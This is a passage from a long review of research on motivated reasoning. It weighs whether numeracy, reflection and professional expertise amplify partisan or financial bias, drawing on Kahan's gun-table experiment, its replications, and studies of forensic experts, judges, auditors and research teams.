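Numeracy raised accuracy by more than 20 points when the correct answer was welcome, but by 11 points at most when it was unwelcome. The accuracy gap between people who welcomed the answer and people who didn't averaged 25 points at low numeracy and 45 at high numeracy. The interaction *d* was therefore 20 points, which is amplification as the equation defines it. The margin of error was 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 36.

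Kahan and colleagues explained the result by selective effort, proposing that everyone starts with a shortcut. If it gives a welcome answer, people stop there, and numerate people are wrong along with everyone else. If it gives an unwelcome answer, people look again, but only the numerate can find the mistake. The less numerate weren't simply giving their party's answer, because then they would have done as well as the numerate whenever that answer was correct.

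Big Think covered the experiment under the headline *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be*, which the results don't support. Numerate people were at least as accurate as less numerate people on every version of the table. They were more biased only in that they did much better when the evidence was welcome.

The estimate for highly numerate people is also based on a small group. The top tenth of the sample was about 110 people. Half of them saw a skin cream table, which leaves roughly 14 for each combination of political side and gun table. Using everyone's answers in the regression could not make up for having so few highly numerate people.

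The average participant was also 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed more crime with a ban than when it showed less. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views already expected a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations can have a large effect on whether they find the right answer. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they expect from gun control as well as in what they want to be true, so expectations, rather than motivated reasoning, might explain part of the gap between them. Assigning the tables at random doesn't separate the two explanations, because participants bring both their expectations and their wishes to whichever table they see.

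### Is it rational to defend the group's view?

Kahan and colleagues didn't regard this bias as a failure of reasoning. In the climate paper, they imagined a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells his colleagues that he is anxious about climate change. They might well shun him, yet nothing he believes, buys or votes for will make a noticeable difference to the climate. So sharing his group's view serves his interests, even if the view is wrong. The later paper calls this "expressive rationality". It is bad for society, because if everyone does it, people are slow to agree on dangers that threaten them all.

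Their argument amounts to a comparison. A self-interested person does better to hold the group's view when

cost of breaking with the group > chance that one's judgment changes the outcome × one's own share of the harm

Suppose a voter would lose $1 million from a bad climate policy but has a one in ten million chance of changing it. Being right about the policy is then worth ten cents to him, far less than keeping his friends.

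The chemist from the opening example can affect the outcome. Suppose there is a one in five chance that her verdict decides whether a dangerous product goes on sale, and that the eventual lawsuits would cost her $200,000 in lost pay and pension. Being right is then worth an expected $40,000 to her. That is a strong reason to be careful, but losing her job might cost her more. The formula also leaves out the harm to customers, which is most of the harm. So the premise that one person's belief changes nothing is false for someone whose job is to assess the risk, but she may still gain from believing what her employer would like.

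Her group could also push her toward reading studies accurately. If she wants the respect of other toxicologists, and they look down on careless work, misreading a study would set her apart from them. Kahan told Janet Raloff of *Science News* that the divide grows with understanding "for ordinary people", and he later studied judges to see whether professional training makes a difference.

The argument shows that bias can benefit people, but not that they misread the table because of that benefit. None of the three studies varied what participants would lose by being wrong or by disagreeing with their friends. The argument also implies that skilled and unskilled people have the same incentive to be biased, so any amplification has to come from what skill allows people to do.

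### Education and polarised beliefs

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on other subjects. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national US survey, and measured education by highest qualification, science courses taken and score on a science quiz. The table shows where the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among more educated people, counting only results that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

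| Wider political gap with more… | General education | Science courses | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | No |

Genetically modified food and nanotechnology were controversial, but neither had become a dispute between left and right. This fits Kahan's view that the effect occurs only when people have a group identity to defend. The results on religion fit his view less well. Religious fundamentalists were more doubtful about nanotechnology than religious liberals were, but education didn't widen that gap.

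Drummond and Fischhoff also used a few questions about nanotechnology and the polar regions to measure something closer to expertise in two of the subjects. People who knew more about the subject were no more polarised than people who knew less. This may be the study's most relevant result for industry insiders, but it is weak evidence because the quizzes were short and the climate analysis included only 141 people.

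Drummond and Fischhoff considered three explanations, one of which was motivated reasoning. A second was that education may increase people's confidence more than their knowledge, and confident people take more extreme positions. Earlier studies had found wider political gaps even among people who merely *thought* they knew a lot about science, which is easier to explain by overconfidence than by skill. The third was that educated people may be more likely to know what their side thinks. In an announcement from Carnegie Mellon University, Fischhoff said that he and Drummond could only speculate about the causes.

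### From the experiment back to the surveys

Even if the gun table result is correct and numerate people use their skill selectively, that may not be why scientifically literate Americans disagree more about the climate. They could have picked up their side's position from the news without weighing any evidence. Their strong views on climate change could also have led them to read more science.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. People who click through a survey without reading it score low on the science questions and answer the risk questions almost at random. Suppose that high and low scorers are really equally divided over climate change, with a gap of 5.6 points between the opposing groups, but one in six low scorers answers at random. Random answers average the same in both groups, so the measured gap among low scorers would shrink by a sixth, to 4.7 points, which would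 account for the entire difference that Kahan and colleagues found.

The surveys also gave people no evidence to judge, so they lack the accuracy scores for welcome and unwelcome evidence needed to estimate *d*. To connect them to the experiment, researchers would need to test whether the people who misread tables in their side's favour also have the most polarised views on climate change. Neither the climate survey nor the gun experiment measured both.

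## Attempts to repeat the result, 2017 to 2026

Kahan and colleagues had estimated that numeracy widened the partisan gap on the gun table by 20 percentage points, give or take 16. That estimate was so imprecise that other researchers needed to repeat the experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues counted ten earlier attempts by other teams, of which one found the effect, six did not and three had mixed results. Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög both co-authored four of the ten, so the attempts came from fewer than ten separate groups.

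### Early failures and the objection to small samples

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people were biased towards answers that suited their politics, but numerate people were no more biased than others. When participants considered competing interpretations of the figures before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people are one-sided when they produce reasons but have an interest in judging other people's reasons well.

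The study had only about 55 participants, and few were conservative. When Kahan complained, Sloman replied that each person had done several tasks, which partly made up for the small sample. Sloman conceded that without more conservatives they had tested only half of the hypothesis.

Kahan and Ellen Peters published a fuller reply in 2017. They argued that researchers needed a large sample of typical Americans to find the effect, and that small samples of easily recruited people could miss it. They also repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again.

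Their objection is statistically sound. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so an experiment a quarter the size of the original would have a margin of about 32 points, larger than the effect itself. A narrow range of skill also widens the margin. If nearly everyone in a sample is good with numbers, there is hardly anyone to compare them with, and halving the spread of numeracy scores widens the margin as much as losing three-quarters of the participants.

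In 2020, Baker and colleagues recruited a larger convenience sample of 1,202 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each of them six tables. Four were about political subjects, including gun control and climate change, and two were about medicine. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people did better on every kind of table, but the gap in performance between welcome and unwelcome answers was about the same for them as for everyone else.

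A flaw in the tables makes this failure to replicate less clear than it looks. Both shortcuts led to the wrong answer in Kahan's version, but because of an oversight in this one, comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer. Kahan's theory was that numerate people see through a misleading shortcut when they dislike where it leads. The top-row shortcut wasn't misleading, so his theory doesn't clearly predict amplification here. About half of the participants were liberal and under a third conservative, and they were more numerate than Kahan's.

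### Results from Europe and Australia

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) used immigration instead of gun control, which doesn't divide most Europeans as it does Americans. Their table showed whether a stricter entry policy made recent immigrants more or less radical. They planned to recruit 1,600 people but could afford only 746, most of them British.

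Egalitarian participants were less likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the strict policy worked, and participants who favoured hierarchy were more likely to. Numeracy made no detectable difference to this bias. Connor and colleagues measured political values on two scales, and their tests of whether numeracy amplified the bias gave P values of 0.72 and 0.87, so chance alone would usually produce effects at least as large. But the numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which makes differences in skill hard to see. Everyone had also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

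Connor and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they had reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect". They meant the bias itself, and added that it was no larger among numerate people. Their list of earlier successful replications is also longer than Stagnaro and colleagues' list. Some of the disagreement over how well the experiment replicates may arise because researchers use one name for both the bias and its amplification by numeracy.

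An Australian study by Nurse and Grant, published in print in 2020, is the only independent success on Stagnaro and colleagues' list. They tested 504 people on climate change and found that numeracy widened the gap. That sample was small by Kahan and Peters's own standard. If the experiment was otherwise as precise as the original, its margin of error would have been about 24 points, so it could have detected the effect only if it overestimated it or if the effect is larger in Australia. Any doubt about Connor and colleagues' result because of its sample size applies equally to this one.

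Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021. Stagnaro and colleagues call its results mixed, but the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), list it among the studies that did not find the effect. A study by Lind and colleagues, published in print in 2022, asked people to assess the effects of taking in refugees. Both papers list it as a failure to replicate.

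### A national sample of Americans

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand designed their experiment to meet the sampling objection. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people from the AmeriSpeak panel, about twice as many as in the original study. Its organisers select households at random and invite them to join, whereas anyone can sign up to Mechanical Turk. Before running the study, they preregistered it and checked with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. Their table used the same numbers as Kahan's.

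Each participant stated a position on one of five subjects (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes), took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table on that subject. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to interpret the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The bias therefore appeared again, but it was smaller than in the original experiment.

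Numeracy helped people about equally whether or not they liked the answer. Its coefficient was 0.111 for welcome answers and 0.110 for unwelcome ones. The interaction, *d* in the equation for amplification, was 0.002 (P = 0.94).

The estimate supports "no protection" only if it is also precise. The lower limit of the confidence interval was −0.04. The upper limit is evidently misprinted, but it should be about as far from the estimate, or roughly 0.04. If the coefficient is for one standard deviation of numeracy, as is usual, the gap could be at most about 9 points wider among people one standard deviation above average than among people one standard deviation below it. Kahan and colleagues estimated 20 points for a broadly similar comparison, but their margin of error allowed an effect as small as 4 points. A true effect of 4 to 9 points would therefore be compatible with both studies, but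 an effect of 20 points would not.

On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the estimate was in the opposite direction from Kahan's. Less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer was welcome, and more numerate people were only 2 points more accurate. That would mean numeracy reduces the bias, but fewer than 500 people saw this table and the interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). The estimate resembled Kahan's only on taxes, and that was not significant either (P = 0.069). Neither result is much evidence alone, and anyone who cited the tax result as support for amplification would also have to explain the reversal on guns.

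After this study, it is hard to blame the failures on unrepresentative samples. It used a large sample of the kind Kahan and Peters had asked for. Participants showed partisan bias, so they cared enough about the subjects for it to appear, and numerate people did better at the task, so the numeracy test worked. But the study did not find that bias increased with numeracy. Nearly a decade separates the two experiments, so defenders of amplification can still argue that it appears only in some political climates, but that would make it a much less general fact about skilled reasoners.

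### Prior beliefs that look like wishes

Even a successful replication might not show motivated reasoning. Reversing a study's result changes both how welcome and how surprising each side finds it. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand proposed that more sophisticated people may rely more on their prior beliefs, rather than on party loyalty.

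Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that a handgun ban reduces crime, but doesn't mind which answer is true. She reads about a study of a kind that gets the right answer 70% of the time. If the study finds that the ban reduced crime, the chance that it is right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%

If it finds that the ban increased crime, the chance that it is right is

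(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

She should trust the same study much less when it contradicts her belief, because it is then more likely to be one of the 30% that are wrong. Someone else with the same belief might take every study at face value.

| Trust in the study | It fits the belief | It contradicts the belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who uses her prior belief | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
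| Reader who takes it at face value | 70% | 70% | None |

If reflective people reason like the first reader and unreflective people like the second, bias seems to be 53 points higher among reflective people. A researcher who knew only that both readers were liberal would think reflection strongly amplified bias, even though neither reader wants a particular answer and the reflective one has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

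This confound is a serious problem for Kahan's study of the reflection test, in which people judged how good a piece of evidence was. It is less serious for the gun table experiment, in which people had to say only what the figures showed, because their beliefs about guns don't change the figures. Prior beliefs could still affect the answers, because people may say what they think is true of the world instead of what the table shows, or check their arithmetic again when the result surprises them.

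*Reasoning about climate change* describes correlational research in which the link between sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers adjusted for people's prior beliefs about the climate. More reflective people relied more on those beliefs when they judged new information. Stagnaro and colleagues also adjusted for prior beliefs in their experiment. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched what they already believed, and a further 8 points when it suited their politics. Neither advantage varied significantly with numeracy. Prior beliefs therefore explain part of the bias in reading tables, but apparently not most of it.

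Adjusting for prior beliefs can also hide real bias. As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note, a prior belief may come from earlier motivated reasoning. The chemist from the opening example may be 80% sure that her product is safe because she has spent ten years looking for flaws only in the alarming studies. If she then doubts the next alarming study as much as Bayes' rule allows, an experiment that adjusts for her prior would find no bias, even though her conclusion is still biased.

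### Comparing people with Bayes' rule

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), tried to avoid the confound by calculating what each person ought to believe. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated the likelihood that each of 16 political statements was true, such as a claim that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. After each rating, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. Later they rated the statements again. Someone who was 60% sure a statement was true and then saw FALSE should have dropped to 43%.

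More reflective people ended up closer to the beliefs that Bayes' rule required, and there was little sign that they deviated further from the rule in their party's favour. But the evidence they saw was only the word TRUE or FALSE, which contains no argument to criticise. If skill amplifies bias by helping people find flaws in unwelcome evidence, this design gave that effect little chance to appear.

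Tappin and colleagues also had a good reason to measure beliefs rather than opinions of the evidence. In Kunda's experiment, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were more critical of research linking it to a disease, but they still became substantially more worried about getting that disease. Similarly, an industry insider who loudly criticizes a study may believe more of it than her criticism suggests.

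*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023) was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected the data. It found a 92% probability that partisan bias was larger in more reflective people. The researchers had set a threshold of 95%, so they rightly concluded that there was no reliable evidence of a link, but the result still leans slightly towards amplification.

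A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic is closer to the subject of risk. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* (2021) reports American data in which more sophisticated Democrats saw more danger in the virus, while more sophisticated Republicans saw slightly less, though the Republican trend could be due to chance. When the researchers controlled for which news media people trusted, most such interactions between party and sophistication disappeared, but the one for perceived risk remained. Like Kahan's climate survey, this one gave participants no evidence to evaluate.

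### Does the original effect need a motive?

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every replication had succeeded. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as changing how much weight one gives to evidence depending on whether it suits one's group. They conclude that his explanation of the gun table involves motivation to reason, but not motivated reasoning as he defines it.

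Kahan's explanation is that numerate people recheck a shortcut only when it gives an unwelcome answer, and then discover that it was wrong. A numerate liberal who rechecks has a political reason for making the effort, but she ends up reading the table correctly. Her colleague who stopped at a welcome shortcut made an ordinary arithmetic mistake. Neither of them recognised what the evidence shows and then discounted it because it was unwelcome.

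Even the decision to think harder may not depend on what people want to be true, since they would recheck figures that surprised them just as they would figures that disappointed them. To separate the effects of surprise and disappointment, researchers would need people who hope for one answer but expect the other, such as a chemist who suspects her product is dangerous but wants it to be safe.

The objection weakens the experiment as support for Kahan's theory of identity protection, but it is less reassuring about experts. A chemist who rechecks only the alarming studies will still form too favourable a view of her product. The effect on people who rely on her advice is the same whether philosophers call this motivated reasoning or motivated effort.

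### Experiments published in 2026

Three studies published in 2026 measured kinds of skill that the gun table does not test. In *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), 504 people in the United Kingdom gave 4,963 ratings of news messages. They favoured messages that suited their views on both political and non-political subjects. Cognitive reflection was at most weakly related to this bias. On political subjects, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased, the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, were inconclusive.

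*Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*, September 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on how people tell others about flawed scientific evidence. This task is closer to an expert's work than reading a table is, because experts have to decide which weaknesses of a study to mention. The researchers measured how well participants could judge the quality of evidence, then checked whether the better judges used that ability differently depending on whether the evidence fitted their beliefs.

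People with high ability described the evidence in a way that favoured their prior beliefs, but no more than people with low ability did, and their descriptions were generally more accurate and more open. This is evidence that high ability does not protect against this bias, and the experiments tested a skill that matters in risk assessment. But they measured bias towards what participants already believed, so a wish for a particular answer may not have been the cause.

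In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,359 Germans 20 factual claims about climate, energy, migration and crime to mark as true or false. The correct answer suited the left for half the claims and the right for the other half. A person who did much better on one half than on the other counted as biased. The size of this bias was almost unrelated to education (a correlation of 0.01), but people who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (0.15).

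The correlation with political knowledge is small, explaining about 2% of the variation between people. It is still interesting because Taber and Lodge found in 2006 that political knowledge amplified motivated reasoning. A recent review, *From political to democratic sophistication*, also describes politically sophisticated people as especially prone to it. But people who follow politics closely also tend to care more about it, and they may have learned more of the facts their own side often repeats. Either would produce a correlation even if knowledge made no one's reasoning worse.

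### Paying people to prefer an answer

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) used money to control what people wanted to be true, which none of these studies did. That makes it more relevant to people with a financial stake. A computer secretly chose one of two urns, X or Y, and showed 193 students at Purdue University the colour of one ball from it. The students then estimated the chance that the computer had chosen X. In one block of the experiment, both urns paid the same. In the other, X paid about 13 cents more, which gave students a reason to hope for X but no evidence about which urn had been chosen.

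The ball could be interpreted in two ways because the urns could have come from either of two carts, A and B, with different mixtures of colours. In one problem, a purple ball meant a 74% chance of urn X if the urns came from cart A, but only 29% if they came from cart B. A purple ball was somewhat more likely with cart B's urns. Weighing both possibilities correctly gives 49%. Someone who considers only the cart that fits best should say 29%, but a slight preference for X could lead them to pick cart A and say 74%.

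Qiao used the block with equal payments to classify the students by method. The extra money raised estimates by 0.5 points among the 132 who weighed both carts, which could easily be chance, and by 8.4 points among the 33 who picked a single cart. When he allowed some groups to make larger random errors than others, the single-cart group grew to 63 and the effect there fell to 4.9 points, but it was still clearly larger than among those who weighed both carts.

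This suggests that money can bias people's beliefs even when no group identity is at stake, which makes the chemist's case look more like a partisan's. It also suggests that the bias depends on how people handle competing explanations. A toxicologist who chooses between the threshold and linear models and then forgets the other has more room for wishful thinking than one who keeps both in mind.

Qiao's results don't show whether cleverer students were more biased. The students took an eight-question test of probabilistic reasoning, but he used their scores mainly to adjust his other estimates and did not report whether the extra money had a larger effect on students with higher scores. The scores also didn't predict who would pick a single cart. Each extra correct answer went with a 0.8-point lower chance of picking one, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. So there is no sign that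 skill affected whether students ended up in the more biased group. Skill could still have changed the size of the bias within each group, which Qiao could check with the data he already has.

### Which claim survives for the general public

In nearly every experiment here, including several that did not find amplification, people judged evidence more favourably when it suited them. This supports the general version of the claim that insiders are biased, although part of the bias comes from prior beliefs rather than wishes. For numerate and reflective people, the best supported of the three claims is that sophistication gives no protection against bias. They are more accurate than others, even on unwelcome evidence, but about equally biased.

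Later studies have not shown that cognitive sophistication amplifies motivated reasoning as a general rule. For numeracy, any effect is probably much smaller than Kahan and colleagues estimated. For reflection, some results weakly favor amplification and others weakly favor the opposite. The evidence for amplification is stronger for political knowledge, though still weak. This matters for the chemist because knowing toxicology is more like knowing a lot about politics than like being good with numbers.

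## Experiments on working professionals, 2010 to 2026

Most people in the gun table experiments had no training in the subject and no employer who preferred one answer. The chemist from the opening example has both. Since 2010, several studies have tested people more like her, who were doing the work they had trained for. In some of them, the answer each person had a reason to prefer was assigned at random.

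### Forensic experts hired by one side

Twenty American states can keep sex offenders confined after their prison sentences end if the court thinks they are likely to reoffend. Prosecution and defence often hire their own psychologists to assess the risk. Studies of real cases had found that prosecution experts tend to give the same offender higher risk scores than defence experts. But lawyers look for experts who already lean their way, so who was paying might not have affected the scores at all.

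In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to a side at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. They offered the experts free training in two standard risk assessments in return for paid work scoring case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 returned three weeks later and met a lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same offenders, for $100 a file. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

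Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Murrie and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which has nothing to do with the interaction *d* in the equation for amplification:

Cohen's *d* = (average prosecution score − average defence score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much experts on the same side differ from each other, so Cohen's *d* is the size of the bias relative to ordinary disagreement. The largest gap was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than 80% of the defence experts.

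Because the experts were randomly assigned to a side, selection cannot explain the gap. Only chance could have put more of the severe experts with the prosecution, and chance rarely produces a gap this large. The surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists could not rule out selection. A short meeting and a modest fee were enough to change how professionals judged a risk, although Murrie stressed that not every expert showed the bias.

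### Room for judgment

The Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R) leaves much more to the expert's judgment than the Static-99R. Experts using the PCL-R must decide, for example, whether an offender is "glib" or "superficially charming", while the Static-99R relies mainly on facts such as age and criminal record. On the PCL-R, which is scored out of 40, prosecution experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher than defence experts did. The gap on the Static-99R was smaller. It was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to a forensic psychologist's account of the study, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

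The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. On the PCL-R, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, while the researchers expected fewer than 3%. This contrast exaggerates the effect of being hired by one side, because the 3% figure reflects only the checklist's usual measurement error, and these experts disagreed far more than that even with others on their own side. For one offender, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35. If the scores follow a bell curve, the disagreement within each side would put the prosecution expert more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs without any bias, so being hired by one side roughly doubled the number of these large gaps.

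A strict scoring rule may also move the bias to a later step. An expert still has to explain a Static-99R score to the court, usually by choosing one of several comparison groups and giving its reoffending rate. Caroline Chevalier and colleagues asked 109 evaluators how they do this. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour practices that convey the lowest possible risk. Two experts could therefore agree on the score and still give the court different impressions of the risk.

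Chevalier's survey could not separate selection from influence, but selection does occur. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, 140 would work for either side or the court, and nobody would work only for the prosecution. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 3.3. In real trials, some experts probably lean towards one side before it hires them, and being hired may push them further.

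### Experienced experts

The bias in Murrie's experiment did not vary with the experts' experience, speciality or attitudes to sex offenders. This fits "no protection" better than amplification, but the test was not sensitive. If half the experts on each side counted as experienced, each comparison would involve about 25 people per group, and the estimated difference in bias between experienced and inexperienced experts would have a margin of error of about 0.8 standard deviations. That is almost as large as the biggest bias the researchers found. The experiment also included no untrained people, so it can't show whether professional training reduced or increased the bias.

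When the researchers asked the experts who was most vulnerable to this bias, those in public jobs named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. This is another example of the bias blind spot, in people who had just seen how their own scores compared with everyone else's.

### Do they believe their own judgments?

The lawyer in Murrie's study had hinted at future work, so some experts may have deliberately skewed their scores. Likewise, the central bankers' published estimates may differ from what they privately think.

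Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. Auditing is the standard example, because companies choose and pay the accountants who check their books. An auditor who knowingly approves misleading accounts to keep a client should give a different answer in private when she has a reason to be accurate. Moore and colleagues therefore compared people's public statements with private judgments for which they had clear incentives to be objective. People affiliated with an interested party favored that party in both, and the researchers concluded that these people believed their own biased assessments.

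A reward for accuracy does little to reduce bias if people think they are already being accurate. The experiments tested the effect of affiliation, so they don't show whether an experienced auditor would be more or less prone to it than a trainee. Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein had earlier argued that stricter accounting standards would not solve the problem either. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, their reason was that people need very little ambiguity to reach a biased judgment.

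Among forensic experts, bias was smaller on the more structured assessment but did not vanish. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a study of expert witnesses who assessed a police interview with a child. The study suggests that allegiance to the client has less effect when the evidence is blatantly bad, but clients seldom need experts in such cases.

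A recent German experiment found bias in how people weighed evidence but not in their conclusions. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. The study randomly assigned them to work for the defence, the court or the victim's side. Those on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those on the victim's side did, but the three groups rated the statement about equally credible. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, people similarly criticised unwelcome research more than they disbelieved it.

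Otzipka and Volbert also describe earlier experiments with mixed results, including one in which letters from the defence or prosecution produced no allegiance. Their own participants had to pass a short test on credibility assessment, but more than half were still students and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. With so few specialists, the experiment provides little evidence about whether expertise changes the bias.

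### Judges and legal questions

Kahan, who had argued that skill amplifies political bias in the general public, got a much more encouraging result with judges. For *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), he, Hoffman and colleagues recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They gave everyone legal problems in which the meaning of a statute was unclear, and varied a politically charged detail that should have made no difference to the answer.

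One problem concerned an officer who had passed information to a family-counselling centre. Some participants read that the centre supported abortion rights, and others read that it opposed abortion. When the centre supported abortion rights, members of the public with opposing values gave nearly the same answers. Kahan reports that 52% of "egalitarian individualists", who dislike social ranks and interference in people's lives, thought the officer had broken the law, as did 53% of "hierarchical communitarians", who respect traditional ranks and put the community first. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists found a violation.

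The judges mostly agreed with each other whatever their values, and so did the lawyers. The law students split along the same lines as the public, though less sharply. But the judges divided over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana much as the public did, so they were not unusually moderate.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with the idea of "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. Lawyers learn through training and practice which features of a case matter to a legal rule. A centre's position on abortion doesn't matter to the rule, so it has little effect on how an experienced lawyer reads the statute. Judges have no comparable training in climate science, so on that subject they reason like everyone else. On this hypothesis, expertise protects people from bias only in their own field.

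The most expert people in the experiment showed the least bias, which is direct evidence against amplification if their training caused the difference. But Kahan and colleagues could not assign people to become judges. Students with strong political motives may leave the law or never reach the bench, so selection could explain part of the pattern. Judges are also older than students and know that their profession expects them to set politics aside.

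Like the judges, the forensic psychologists were working in their own field, so expertise alone can't be enough to protect people from bias. One difference is motive, since no one had hired the judges and their pay and careers did not depend on the answer. Kahan's result suggests that a toxicologist could keep her politics out of a rat study, but her employer's interests might still influence her.

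The professions also differ in how much their members agree on the right answer. The judges and lawyers reached similar verdicts, whereas forensic experts on the same side gave very different PCL-R scores. Training may protect people best where it teaches them all to reach the same conclusion, because a biased answer is then easier to notice. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain both results. Toxicologists disagree over Chemical B and over safe doses, which makes them more like the forensic psychologists.

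### One dataset and 71 research teams

Industry scientists also decide how to analyse data, and a large experiment examined how social scientists make such decisions. In 2018 Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as state housing and health care. All 71 teams, made up of 158 researchers, received the same international survey data. They first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it however they thought best, producing 1,253 statistical models in total.

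Before analysing the data, the researchers said whether their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used these answers to look for bias. They called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing the laws, and anti-immigration if at least one member clearly favoured toughening them.

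Each model estimates how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.05 means support rises by five points.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate, unadjusted | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Adjusted estimate, compared with moderates | −0.057 | 0 | 0.027 |
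| Models with a large, significant negative effect | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Average score in blind review | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

Borjas and Breznau found that the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by about 0.085 after adjusting for academic discipline, statistical skill, experience of the topic and team size. This is a large gap, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates.

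The researchers had also said what they expected to find. Their expectations were almost unrelated to their views on immigration law (a correlation of −0.08), and adjusting for them barely changed the gap. Prior belief is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the gun table experiment. It is less clear what the researchers hoped to find. A reader commenting on Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it will weaken support for welfare.

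Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices about the analysis:

- whether to combine attitudes to different social programmes into one measure
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of respondents by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

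The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau replaced each model's estimate with the average estimate from all the models that used the same combination. The gap between the two camps was still 0.058, or 68% of the original. With another measure of each team's views, the share was 54%.

The 68% may be too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. Each of those averages therefore comes from one side's results alone and also reflects anything else those teams did differently.

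Other participants had scored the designs without knowing who proposed them or what results they gave. The table shows these scores in standard deviations from the average. Both committed groups scored below the moderates, which might mean that strong views lead to worse research. But reviewers may also have preferred conventional designs, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design can be closer to the truth.

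### How a wish can reach a result without a false step

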